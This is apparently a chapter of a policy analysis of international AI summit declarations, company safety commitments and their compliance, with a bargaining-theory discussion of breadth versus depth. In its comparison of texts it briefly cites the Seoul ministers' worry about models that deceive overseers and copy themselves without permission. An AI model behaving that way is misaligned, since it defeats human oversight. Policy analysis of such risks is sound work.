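Two weeks after A Coruña, both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Neither text was binding, so the difference must lie in their content. Principles about weapons describe conduct that a defence ministry controls, and critics could later cite them against it. A statement that people everywhere should benefit from AI exposes a government to much less criticism, whatever it does afterwards.

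In Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries agreed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, its headquarters will tentatively be in Shanghai, and Chinese officials describe the organization as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation.

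Signing that agreement differs from endorsing a summit declaration because the signatories are setting up an organisation, which normally involves a treaty, ratification, a budget and a governing body. Members have to keep paying and attending after the conference. The 29 signatures in Shanghai may therefore represent more commitment than the 92 in New Delhi, though that will depend on how many of the 29 states complete the process and what the organisation then does. China had a strong interest in a high number of signatories at the launch, and signing requires little of a state until the organisation exists.

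Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes the declaration as an agreement to partner on secure technology supply chains. A second summit on 25 and 26 June 2026 added ten partners, including Argentina, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU. The European Commission signed on the EU's behalf (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, European Commission, 2026).

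The totals vary here too. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after the June summit, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) gives 25 by August. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The figures are compatible if the June total includes the EU and one more state signed over the summer. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, so some lists leave it out.

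The June summit produced a second text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. The signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This commitment is much closer to Vance's argument in Paris than anything in the summit declarations is. The American government is evidently willing to join multilateral statements on AI policy, but it prefers to write them and choose who signs.

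In November 2026, ten governments signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reported that officials from the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed it. The partners agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour amid competition with China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Nine months earlier, India had hosted China at its own summit in New Delhi, and both countries had endorsed the declaration there. Indian officials evidently saw no conflict between the two signatures, and the texts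 themselves do not conflict, since the New Delhi declaration does not address which countries should have access to sensitive technology.

### What a signature is evidence of

A signature shows that a government was willing to accept a text on a particular date. It is weaker evidence that the government wanted the text, or that its officials understand the words as other signatories do. Russia and Ukraine both signed the New Delhi declaration, as did Iran and Israel. They do not agree on what "secure" AI is for, and the declaration did not require them to. When nearly every major power signs a text, one likely reason is that the drafters removed whatever any of them would have refused.

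The refusals show that governments do read these texts and care about the wording. The United States and Britain accepted some embarrassment in Paris to avoid endorsing a document with no legal force, which they would have had no reason to do if signatures meant nothing. Officials can also cite their government's endorsement when they ask for staff or money, and other governments can quote it back to the signatory. These effects are modest and hard to measure.

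A missing signature is even harder to interpret. India did not sign the Seoul Declaration, apparently because its leaders did not take part in that session. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration after almost a year, and Colombia joined the New Delhi declaration after a few weeks. The Paris refusals are the clearest cases because both governments were present, had the text and gave some explanation. China's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement is less clear than the Paris refusals but clearer than the other cases.

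A signature is also little help in predicting what a government will do later, particularly after an election. The Biden administration endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts, and the Trump administration refused the next one, in February 2025, within a month of taking office. The change of administration explains that reversal but not the second, in February 2026, when the United States endorsed a text under the same president. The subject of the draft is a better guide than past signatures to whether the United States will sign in Geneva.

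It is hard to test whether governments act on what they sign, because the declarations rarely name an act and a date. The only date for future action in the Bletchley Declaration is in its last sentence, where the countries look forward to meeting again in 2024, which they did. The Seoul ministers went further by planning to identify, with companies and researchers, the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the agreement as a major result of the meeting. Nearly nine months later, the Paris statement contained no such thresholds, and two of the governments that had made the plan did not sign it.

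Governments have also acted without signing the related declaration. Kenya did not endorse the Seoul Declaration, but it became a founding member of the Network that grew out of it. The United States refused to sign in Paris, but the US centre continued testing and later signed new agreements with developers.

Pax Silica may eventually provide a better test of what a signature shows, because the State Department has offered funding for projects under it. In July 2026 the department invited applications for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a system that speeds up shipments of semiconductors, AI equipment and critical minerals by certifying where they come from. The first pilot is with the ports and customs authorities of Panama, which had signed the declaration days earlier. The connection between signing and taking part is still loose, however. Bean,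 who supports the initiative, sees few tangible results so far and notes that the second phase would include Indonesia, which has not signed.

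## Companies as guests and as signatories

Companies take part in AI summits as guests and as signatories. Guest companies send executives to talk with ministers and heads of government, sometimes in closed sessions. Signatories agree to company commitments. A company can be one without the other. The Chinese technology company Tencent attended the summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul but never signed the safety commitments that developers made in Seoul. Inflection AI, an American developer, signed them, although the hosts did not list it as a participant.

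### Which developers came

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees at Bletchley Park, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 40 entries for industry and related organisations. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, as well as chip companies, a defence firm and a trade association. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Two Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, attended.

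The UK government's list of participants in Seoul is much shorter, with 18 industry entries. Alibaba and Nvidia are no longer on it, while the number of South Korean companies rose from two to four. Tencent is the only Chinese company on the list. It does not include Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company that signed the commitments in May 2024.

Company attendance in Paris is harder to reconstruct, partly because the summit had so many affiliated events. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver executives to attend AI Action Summit in Paris next week* (2025) named Naver chief executive Choi Soo-yeon and Samsung chief technical officer Cheun Kyung-whoon as expected guests. Tanner and colleagues see the Paris summit as the start of a French strategy to place the leading companies alongside states.

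Daily Excelsior's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi posed for a group photograph in New Delhi with Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Alexandr Wang of Meta. Arthur Mensch, who heads Mistral, gave a keynote. Fortune reported that OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of an Indian company's new data centre unit and that Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru. A host that hopes its guests will invest has a reason not to press them too hard on safety, though nobody has shown that this happened in New Delhi.

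### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based in Abu Dhabi.

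Nvidia, the start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) found their names in an update to the British government's web page. That brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the best-known Chinese developers, have never signed.

The central promise had a deadline. Each company would publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered commitments. Under the most important of them, a company has to:

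- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples;
- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds, including security for the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that a model learns in training, which a thief could copy);
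- set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all.

The companies also agreed to report publicly on how they carry out these commitments. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they should share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. If a company changes its approach, it must tell the public and explain why.

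The companies kept the main decisions for themselves. Each company sets its own thresholds, with "input" from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed one. But the text also says it "should be possible to assess" whether a threshold has been breached, so publishing a vague threshold on time does not meet the commitment.

Companies also signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge that week, which is easy to confuse with the safety commitments. Its 14 signatories, eight of which also signed the safety commitments, agreed to promote diversity and inclusion so that everyone can benefit from AI, The Korea Times reported.

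### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the original 16 signatories just after the Paris summit. Ten of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise by 10 February. A company could publish something and still fall short, as xAI did with a draft released on the day the summit opened. Six companies got an F. The best grade was Anthropic's B-, and even the stronger frameworks had vague risk thresholds.

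Signatories do better on a simpler count of who has published a framework. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, lists 12 published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: those of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, bringing the total to eight of the 20 signatories.

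*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) put the number at 12 in May 2025, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still found 12 in September 2026. Companies that missed the deadline by more than a few months have apparently felt little pressure to catch up. None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, but neither has Mistral, whose chief executive is a regular guest of governments.

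*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each of the 12 documents on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A researcher scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, giving lower marks for wording such as "may consider", and two colleagues reviewed the scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33% and Cohere was last with 8%. The median was 18%.

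These scores measure the companies against a deliberately high standard chosen by Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, so they don't show what percentage of the Seoul promise each company kept. Companies may also do more or less in practice than they write down, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. But some of the gaps concern things the companies promised in Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most companies also left themselves discretion over major steps such as pausing development.

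Zhu examined the promise to explain changes. He compared successive versions of the frameworks, traced 710 commitments across them, and checked whether a reader could learn what had changed from each company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. For the eight revisions with such an account, readers could not have learned of 64% of the material changes from it. That figure includes changes the company mentioned only in general terms. Without them it is 30%. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

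Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, or moved them to another document. For instance, Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

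Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 64% figure is less certain than it looks. They agreed much more on which changes were material and on their direction. The finding that most revisions loosen commitments is therefore more reliable, although loosening a commitment may sometimes be reasonable.

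### What companies promised in New Delhi

Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the opening ceremony on 19 February 2026, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants, along with four Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket), but no Chinese company.

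Companies have committed to publishing anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They have also committed to strengthening the testing of their models in underrepresented languages and cultural settings, especially those of the Global South. Fortune reported no deadline for either commitment.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | Deadline | What the company decides |
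|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | Whether it exists and contains thresholds | Paris summit, February 2025 | Where to set the thresholds |
| Seoul: not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | Little, unless the company or an outside tester releases results | None; applies to every frontier model | Whether its safeguards are good enough |
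| New Delhi: publish findings on usage | Whether it publishes any | None reported | Which figures to release |
| New Delhi: strengthen testing across languages | Whether it reports results by language | None reported | What counts as stronger |

The Seoul promise to publish is the easiest to check, which is why METR and the Midas Project could track compliance. The New Delhi promises are less demanding and set no deadline, so nobody can call a company late. Only the company has the data behind its usage findings, so an outsider cannot tell whether it left out the unflattering parts. Claims about languages are easier to test, since a researcher with access to a released model can ask it the same questions in Hindi and English. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous has the most at stake and is the hardest to verify.

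Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for stronger controls on AI, called it "a good sign" that the New Delhi summit had produced any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, complained that child safety, national security and loss of control were discussed in the corridors but left out of the official outcome.

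### Executives at the leaders' table

Leaders have begun to invite executives to meetings that companies did not previously attend. For the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta, Mistral AI and several start-ups. They joined the leaders for a working lunch about regulation, networks and AI infrastructure, a step that Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. The G7 also has a system for companies to report how they manage AI risks. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched it at the Paris summit, and officials updated it in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention it in their texts from Évian.

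The AI for Good Global Commission goes further by including executives as members. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, launched it on 2 July 2026 with Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo. The industry members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Aidan Gomez of Cohere, James Manyika of Google and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm. The commission first met on 8 July and made it a priority to connect the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That aim can be worthwhile even though companies that sell chips and cloud computing have a commercial interest in it.

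Governments also seek out executives individually. Cherney and Yang reported that South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, held separate meetings with Huang, Altman, Amodei and Hock Tan of the chip company Broadcom before an AI summit in San Francisco.

### The case for having developers there, and the case against

Developers know things that governments need to know. Before a launch, their staff may be the only people who have used a model, and afterwards they hold the records of how customers use it. They also control the model, so where no law forbids a release, a promise not to deploy a dangerous model is useful only if the company that owns it makes the promise. Ministers who negotiated such a promise without the companies might also ask for tests that nobody knows how to run. Ritchie and colleagues note that the Seoul commitments avoided this problem by drawing on frameworks that Anthropic,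 OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

Critics can also argue that if the commitments follow what three leading developers were already doing, those developers gave up little by signing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects more broadly that the companies design the commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria for evaluation, and don't have to justify their safety decisions to anyone. Competition makes this worse, because a company that relaxes its standards puts pressure on the others to follow. Several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have released, and Stelling and colleagues point out that this could let the whole industry loosen its standards together.

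Defenders of the commitments can answer that published promises are useful to outsiders. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company which copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so critics can ask for measures that a competitor has already adopted. Legislators have also built on the frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and to justify material changes within 30 days, and can fine them up to $1 million for violating it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires its signatories to have one.

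Critics reply that a law holding a company to its own document still lets the company rewrite it. Zhu found no fall in unexplained changes after the California law took effect in January 2026, though he had only eight revisions to compare. Earlier voluntary promises also give reason for doubt. Of the four developers that agreed to pre-release testing at Bletchley Park, three had reportedly not given the UK institute access by late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). In the same article, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, argued that voluntary pledges need regulation behind them.

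Companies could answer part of the objection by letting outsiders check whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning such reviews. These reviews would help with compliance but would not fix thresholds that are too lax.

The argument from knowledge seems right, but it justifies a smaller role than companies often get. It is a good reason to question developers closely and require information from them, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk the public should bear, since knowing how a model works does not qualify anyone to make that choice for other people. In practice, consulting developers and letting them decide are hard to separate, because officials who depend on developers for the technical facts will struggle to dispute a risk threshold with them unless their government employs people who have tested the models themselves.

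## How the mix of participants affects the agenda and the text

Developers are one influence among several on what governments write at a summit. The host, the other delegations and even governments that stay at home can affect the agenda and the declaration, mainly in four ways:

- The host chooses the theme and writes the first draft, and the other governments spend the following weeks amending it.
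- Every signatory has to accept the same text, so it can go no further than the least willing of them allows.
- People who take part in the drafting, or in consultations beforehand, supply ideas and wording.
- Drafters leave out whatever they expect an important state to refuse, sometimes before that state has objected.

A powerful government can therefore change a declaration without sending anybody to the summit.

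### The host's theme and first draft

Each declaration closely follows the host's programme. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, and much of the Bletchley Declaration is about the risks of frontier AI. The hosts in Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to safety, and the ministers' statement has a section on each. France set up tracks on subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture. India built its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, and the New Delhi Declaration has seven matching sections.

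A host's view of the risks also affects the text. Shortly before the Paris summit, Transformer's *Leaked* reported that Anne Bouverot, who led France's preparations, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Her team was unlikely to build a draft around them. Velasco and colleagues had pointed out that the first hosts had expertise in the safety of advanced AI that later hosts might not match.

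The list of Paris signatories on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) helps separate the host's influence from that of the other governments. At least 21 of the 27 states that endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement also endorsed the Paris one. The Seoul statement of May 2024 included several paragraphs on weapons and loss of human control, but the Paris statement of February 2025 mentions neither. It is unlikely that all 21 governments lost interest in these subjects within nine months, so most of them would probably have signed a stronger text if France had offered one.

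The agenda also affects who comes. Velasco and colleagues warned that France's wide range of topics could shift the focus from the few developers of advanced AI to a much larger group of technology companies. A host that puts jobs and culture on the programme will invite people who work on them, and those people will want both subjects in the text. So when the guest list and the declaration change together, the new guests did not necessarily cause the change in the declaration.

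### Breadth against depth

The idea that the least willing party limits what a group can agree on predates the summits. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) traces it to the political scientist Arild Underdal. He argued that when states can act only if all the significant parties agree, and judge a measure purely on its merits, they will adopt only what the least enthusiastic party accepts. He assumed that each state acts rationally and cares only about its own gains.

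In an example with invented numbers, five states will each sign any commitment up to a maximum strength: 2 for state A, 4 for B, 6 for C, 7 for D and 9 for E. A commitment of strength 2 might be a promise to keep talking, and one of strength 9 a promise to block the release of untested models.

| Strength of the text | States that sign | Number of signatories | Strength × signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
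| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | B, C, D, E | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | C, D, E | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | D, E | 2 | 14 |
| 9 | E | 1 | 9 |

*Illustration only: the numbers do not measure real governments.*

A host that wants as many signatories as possible writes a text of strength 2, while one that wants the most total commitment, measured crudely as strength times the number of signatories, chooses strength 6 and accepts that A and B will not sign. Leaving states out allows a stronger text only if the least willing are among those left out. A and E on their own, for example, can agree only on strength 2, the same as all five states together.

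The multiplication also wrongly treats all states as equally important. If most frontier developers are in state A, a strong text without A's signature applies to very few frontier models, and the host may prefer the weak text that A would sign. Underdal later added a similar qualification, that only states indispensable to an agreement have a veto in practice. Hovi and Sprinz note that even a superpower may not be indispensable, since the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force without the United States.

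*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) concludes that states that want a deep agreement may do well to found it with the most committed countries and admit others in order of their preferences. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) explains the model behind this conclusion, in which members vote, using eleven states ranked from most to least cooperative. A simple majority vote among all eleven produces the policy that the sixth state prefers, while the same vote among only the five most cooperative produces the policy that the third prefers, which is more demanding.

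Gilligan replies that the conflict between breadth and depth in such models comes from the assumption that all members must adopt the same level of policy. Many treaties don't require this. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, each country had its own level of permitted pollution. In Gilligan's model, a proposer names the states to invite and a separate level for each, and bargaining starts again if any of them refuses. Admitting a reluctant state then doesn't reduce what the others do, and a broad agreement can even be deeper than a narrow one.

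In the example, each of the five states could commit up to its own limit, for a total of 28 instead of 18. A host could reach 22 with two texts, one of strength 2 for all five and one of strength 6 for C, D and E.

Summit declarations leave signatories room to differ, even though all of them endorse the same words, so they only appear to fit the assumption that Gilligan criticises. The countries at Bletchley Park agreed that their approaches may vary with "national circumstances". DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the European Union endorsed the New Delhi declaration but withheld support from some of its projects, which it thought duplicated work at the UN. A government that can choose how much of a declaration to carry out has less reason to insist on weakening it for everyone.

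Evidence from other fields is mixed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines the world trade system (the GATT and later the WTO) with a standard statistical model of trade between pairs of countries. Both had the largest effect on trade when they had the fewest members, and the effect eventually became statistically insignificant as more countries joined. Gilligan uses the GATT as a counterexample, because its founders invited countries widely and excluded none for being too protectionist. The two findings are compatible, since founders can overlook a problem that appears only as membership grows.

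*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) tested whether more demanding agreements attract fewer countries, using data on more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations. Monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect on participation, while financial or technical assistance raised it. If AI declarations work the same way, a host that asks for precise promises will get fewer signatories, but could win some back by offering access to computing power or training. The comparison is loose, because ratifying a treaty is a much bigger step than endorsing a declaration, and the data leave out negotiations that never produced a treaty.

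### The declarations compared

The table compares the five summit texts on five subjects. The Seoul leaders' column includes the Statement of Intent annexed to their declaration.

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul, leaders | Seoul, ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" is possible | Only a "broad range of risks" | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Only risks to "information integrity" | Only "potential security aspects" |
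| Testing before release | Developers should test; nothing on when | Shared testing methods; nothing on when | Outside evaluation of models that could pose severe risks; nothing on when | Nothing | Nothing, apart from shared tools and benchmarks |
| Evaluation bodies | "Public sector capability" | Create or expand institutes and link them | Institutes plan to share datasets and develop testing guidelines | Nothing | Nothing |
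| Access and development | Capacity building for developing countries | Bridging digital divides | A section on inclusivity, with education and joint research | First of six priorities; a new public-interest platform | Most of the text |
| Sovereignty | Policies may vary with "national circumstances" | "In line with our governance frameworks" | Each government acts in its own jurisdiction | Countries must have "ownership" of their strategies | "Respecting national sovereignty" |

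The summit texts became more specific about severe risk before they became vague. At Bletchley Park, the countries were worried about misuse and loss of control, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Seoul ministers described things a dangerous model might do, such as help a terrorist group produce a chemical weapon, or deceive its overseers and copy itself without permission. The Paris statement has one three-sentence paragraph on safety, in which the signatories mainly praise the earlier summits. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

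None of the five texts contains a promise to test models before release. The clearest such promise is in a separate statement on safety testing from the second day at Bletchley Park, published by the UK government. The participants agreed that models should be tested for potentially harmful capabilities both before and after deployment. Governments also planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where the model would be in use. The Seoul leaders acknowledged that statement in their annex, but the ministers, who met a day later in a larger group, did not.

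Evaluation bodies were most prominent in Seoul, and later declarations do not mention them. The Paris signatories planned new observatories to gather evidence on energy use and jobs. The New Delhi signatories took note of an international network of institutions for using AI in science.

Access and development were already concerns at the first summit, at Bletchley Park, where countries wanted to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. By the New Delhi summit, access and development had become the main subject. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in the global agenda from AI safety towards diffusion, adoption and development. Singh (2026) welcomes this shift, arguing that the summit established development as a legitimate purpose of international AI cooperation, not something to consider only after safety.

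Singh's point matters for the comparison because a declaration about access can omit weapons without being shallow. The New Delhi text is shallow because it sets no target for computing power, money or training places, even though access is its chosen subject.

Only the New Delhi Declaration contains the word "sovereignty", but governments had protected their freedom of action in every earlier text, so the wording changed more than the substance.

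### Where the simple model fits and where it fails

The two days at Bletchley Park fit the model well. 28 states and the EU agreed on general language about testing, and then ten states and the EU agreed on something firmer under the same host. China, which might have been the least willing, was not in the smaller group. But Britain had planned the second day around testing, and the leading developers took part in it. The second agreement was also a chair's statement, in which the host summarises what participants agreed. Such statements usually need less line-by-line negotiation than joint declarations.

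In Seoul, however, the text with more endorsers contained far more about severe risk. The ministers' text has 28 endorsers and the leaders' text has 11. All 11 also endorsed the ministers' text, so they evidently did not object to its contents. The leaders wrote a more general declaration, as heads of government often do, and left the details to their ministers. The least willing signatory limits what a text can include, but the drafters may include much less than that signatory would accept.

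The Paris summit is the most serious problem for the model. The summit statement required very little of its signatories, so under the model every state in the example would have signed it, but two of the most important states at the summit refused.

One reason is that a government can find a text too weak as well as too strong. Suppose state E, with the highest limit, also refuses anything below strength 3. A text of strength 2 then gets four signatories (A, B, C and D), and so does a text of strength 4 (B, C, D and E). Weakening the text from 4 to 2 gains A but loses E. Britain's stated reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, described earlier, fit this pattern.

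The other reason is that states disagree about more than how strong the commitments should be. The American objections seem to have concerned the text's subject matter, so France could not have met them by weakening its commitments. Hovi and Sprinz point out that Underdal's law requires a single scale on which proposals can be ranked from less to more ambitious, but "inclusive" and "sustainable" do not fit on a scale from weak to strong testing.

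Commitments could also disappear easily between Seoul and Paris because each summit host starts a new text. In some international organisations, a rule stays in force until the members agree to drop it. Hovi and Sprinz observe that the last word then passes from the least enthusiastic member to the most enthusiastic one, who can veto the repeal. Summit promises have no comparable protection. Nobody in Paris had to vote against the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds to drop it, because the French draft could leave it out.

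### What drafters leave out in advance

The New Delhi text changed in ways that would have pleased the US government. According to DGA Group, a consultancy, a proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. The word "inclusivity" does not appear in the final text, even though it was central to Prime Minister Modi's speech. DGA Group thinks outside pressure softened these provisions, but does not say whose. The word "governance" is also missing, and at the summit the American delegation rejected global governance of AI.

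The pattern suggests that somebody wanted an American signature, but it does not show how the words came to be removed. The Indian drafters may have cut them because they expected an objection, or American officials may have asked them to. India may also have preferred "trusted" for its own reasons. In any case, the change came early. A European note on opening discussions about the declaration is dated 15 January 2026 (*Commission's intention to enter into discussions*, Austrian Parliament, 2026), and by 10 February the Council of the European Union was circulating a text that barely changed afterwards.

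The hosts were still collecting endorsements during the summit. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said on the Friday that more than 70 had signed and that he hoped to pass 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said. India was prioritizing broad support, though the wording was settled by then and it was only looking for more governments to accept it.

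France had a similar warning and did not act on it. Transformer published a leaked draft of the summit statement, dated 30 January 2025, and predicted that its language on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability could keep the Trump administration from signing. In the same article, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK institute, said that if the United States refused, Britain should strongly consider refusing as well. Both countries refused. The statement that the other governments endorsed on 11 February is almost identical to the draft.

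On 4 February, *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the latest French drafts had scaled back other plans, including those on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance. These cuts may have helped to keep some signatories, but they kept the vocabulary the Americans disliked. France may have valued its title and themes more than an American signature, while India apparently made the opposite choice a year later.

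### What different participants ask for

It is much harder to show that attendees supplied particular words, because governments rarely publish who proposed what. A few passages suggest that they did. The ministers at Seoul, including those from India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, wrote that testing methods should take cultural and linguistic diversity into account. The leaders' annex on the science of AI safety, endorsed by a much wealthier group, has no such line. The Paris signatories, who included the African Union Commission, acknowledged the African Union's AI strategy.

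However, people can influence the text without attending the summit. Nick Moës, who heads the think tank The Future Society, told Transformer that the planned energy observatory matched recommendations his organisation had received in a consultation before the Paris summit. This suggests that people outside the delegations can contribute through consultations, though the match does not prove that this one produced the observatory.

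The more than 1,500 written submissions to the UN Dialogue are the clearest evidence that participants have different priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

Most governments have no frontier developer in their country and worry about being left behind, which may explain why they ranked capacity-building above safety. Governments can also receive capacity-building as money, equipment or training, whereas the benefits of safety rules are less visible. The consultation was not an opinion poll, since people chose whether to write in. The ranking also doesn't show how large the gaps were, and safety may have come a close second among governments. In any case, the organisers did not have to choose between the two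 subjects.

The result suggests that the type of participant may matter more than the number. Adding 60 governments to a meeting will probably lead to more discussion of access, while adding researchers and campaigners will probably lead to more discussion of safety. But governments negotiate and endorse the summit declaration. AI safety advocates attended the New Delhi summit in large numbers, according to DGA Group, but their concerns were not included in the declaration.

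### How much attendance explains

The host, the American government and the size of the summit all changed in the nine months between Seoul and Paris. Four summits are too few to isolate the effect of any one of these changes statistically, but the timing and the texts make some explanations more plausible than others.

The change of host best explains the change in subject matter. France and India both attended the Bletchley Park summit and endorsed its language on catastrophic harm, but wrote very different texts when they hosted. The change of government in Washington explains the American refusal to sign the Paris declaration, and probably some of the words missing from the New Delhi text. It doesn't explain the French agenda, because France chose its themes in 2024, before Donald Trump took office.

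Commercial interest, like the change of hosts, pushed the agenda away from safety. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* calls the Paris summit a successful fundraiser. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* suggests that the French approach made consensus harder but helped attract the money. In India, the domestic conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $110 billion and $100 billion for AI infrastructure, according to DGA Group. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* attributes the wider shift away from safety more to competition between the United States and China.

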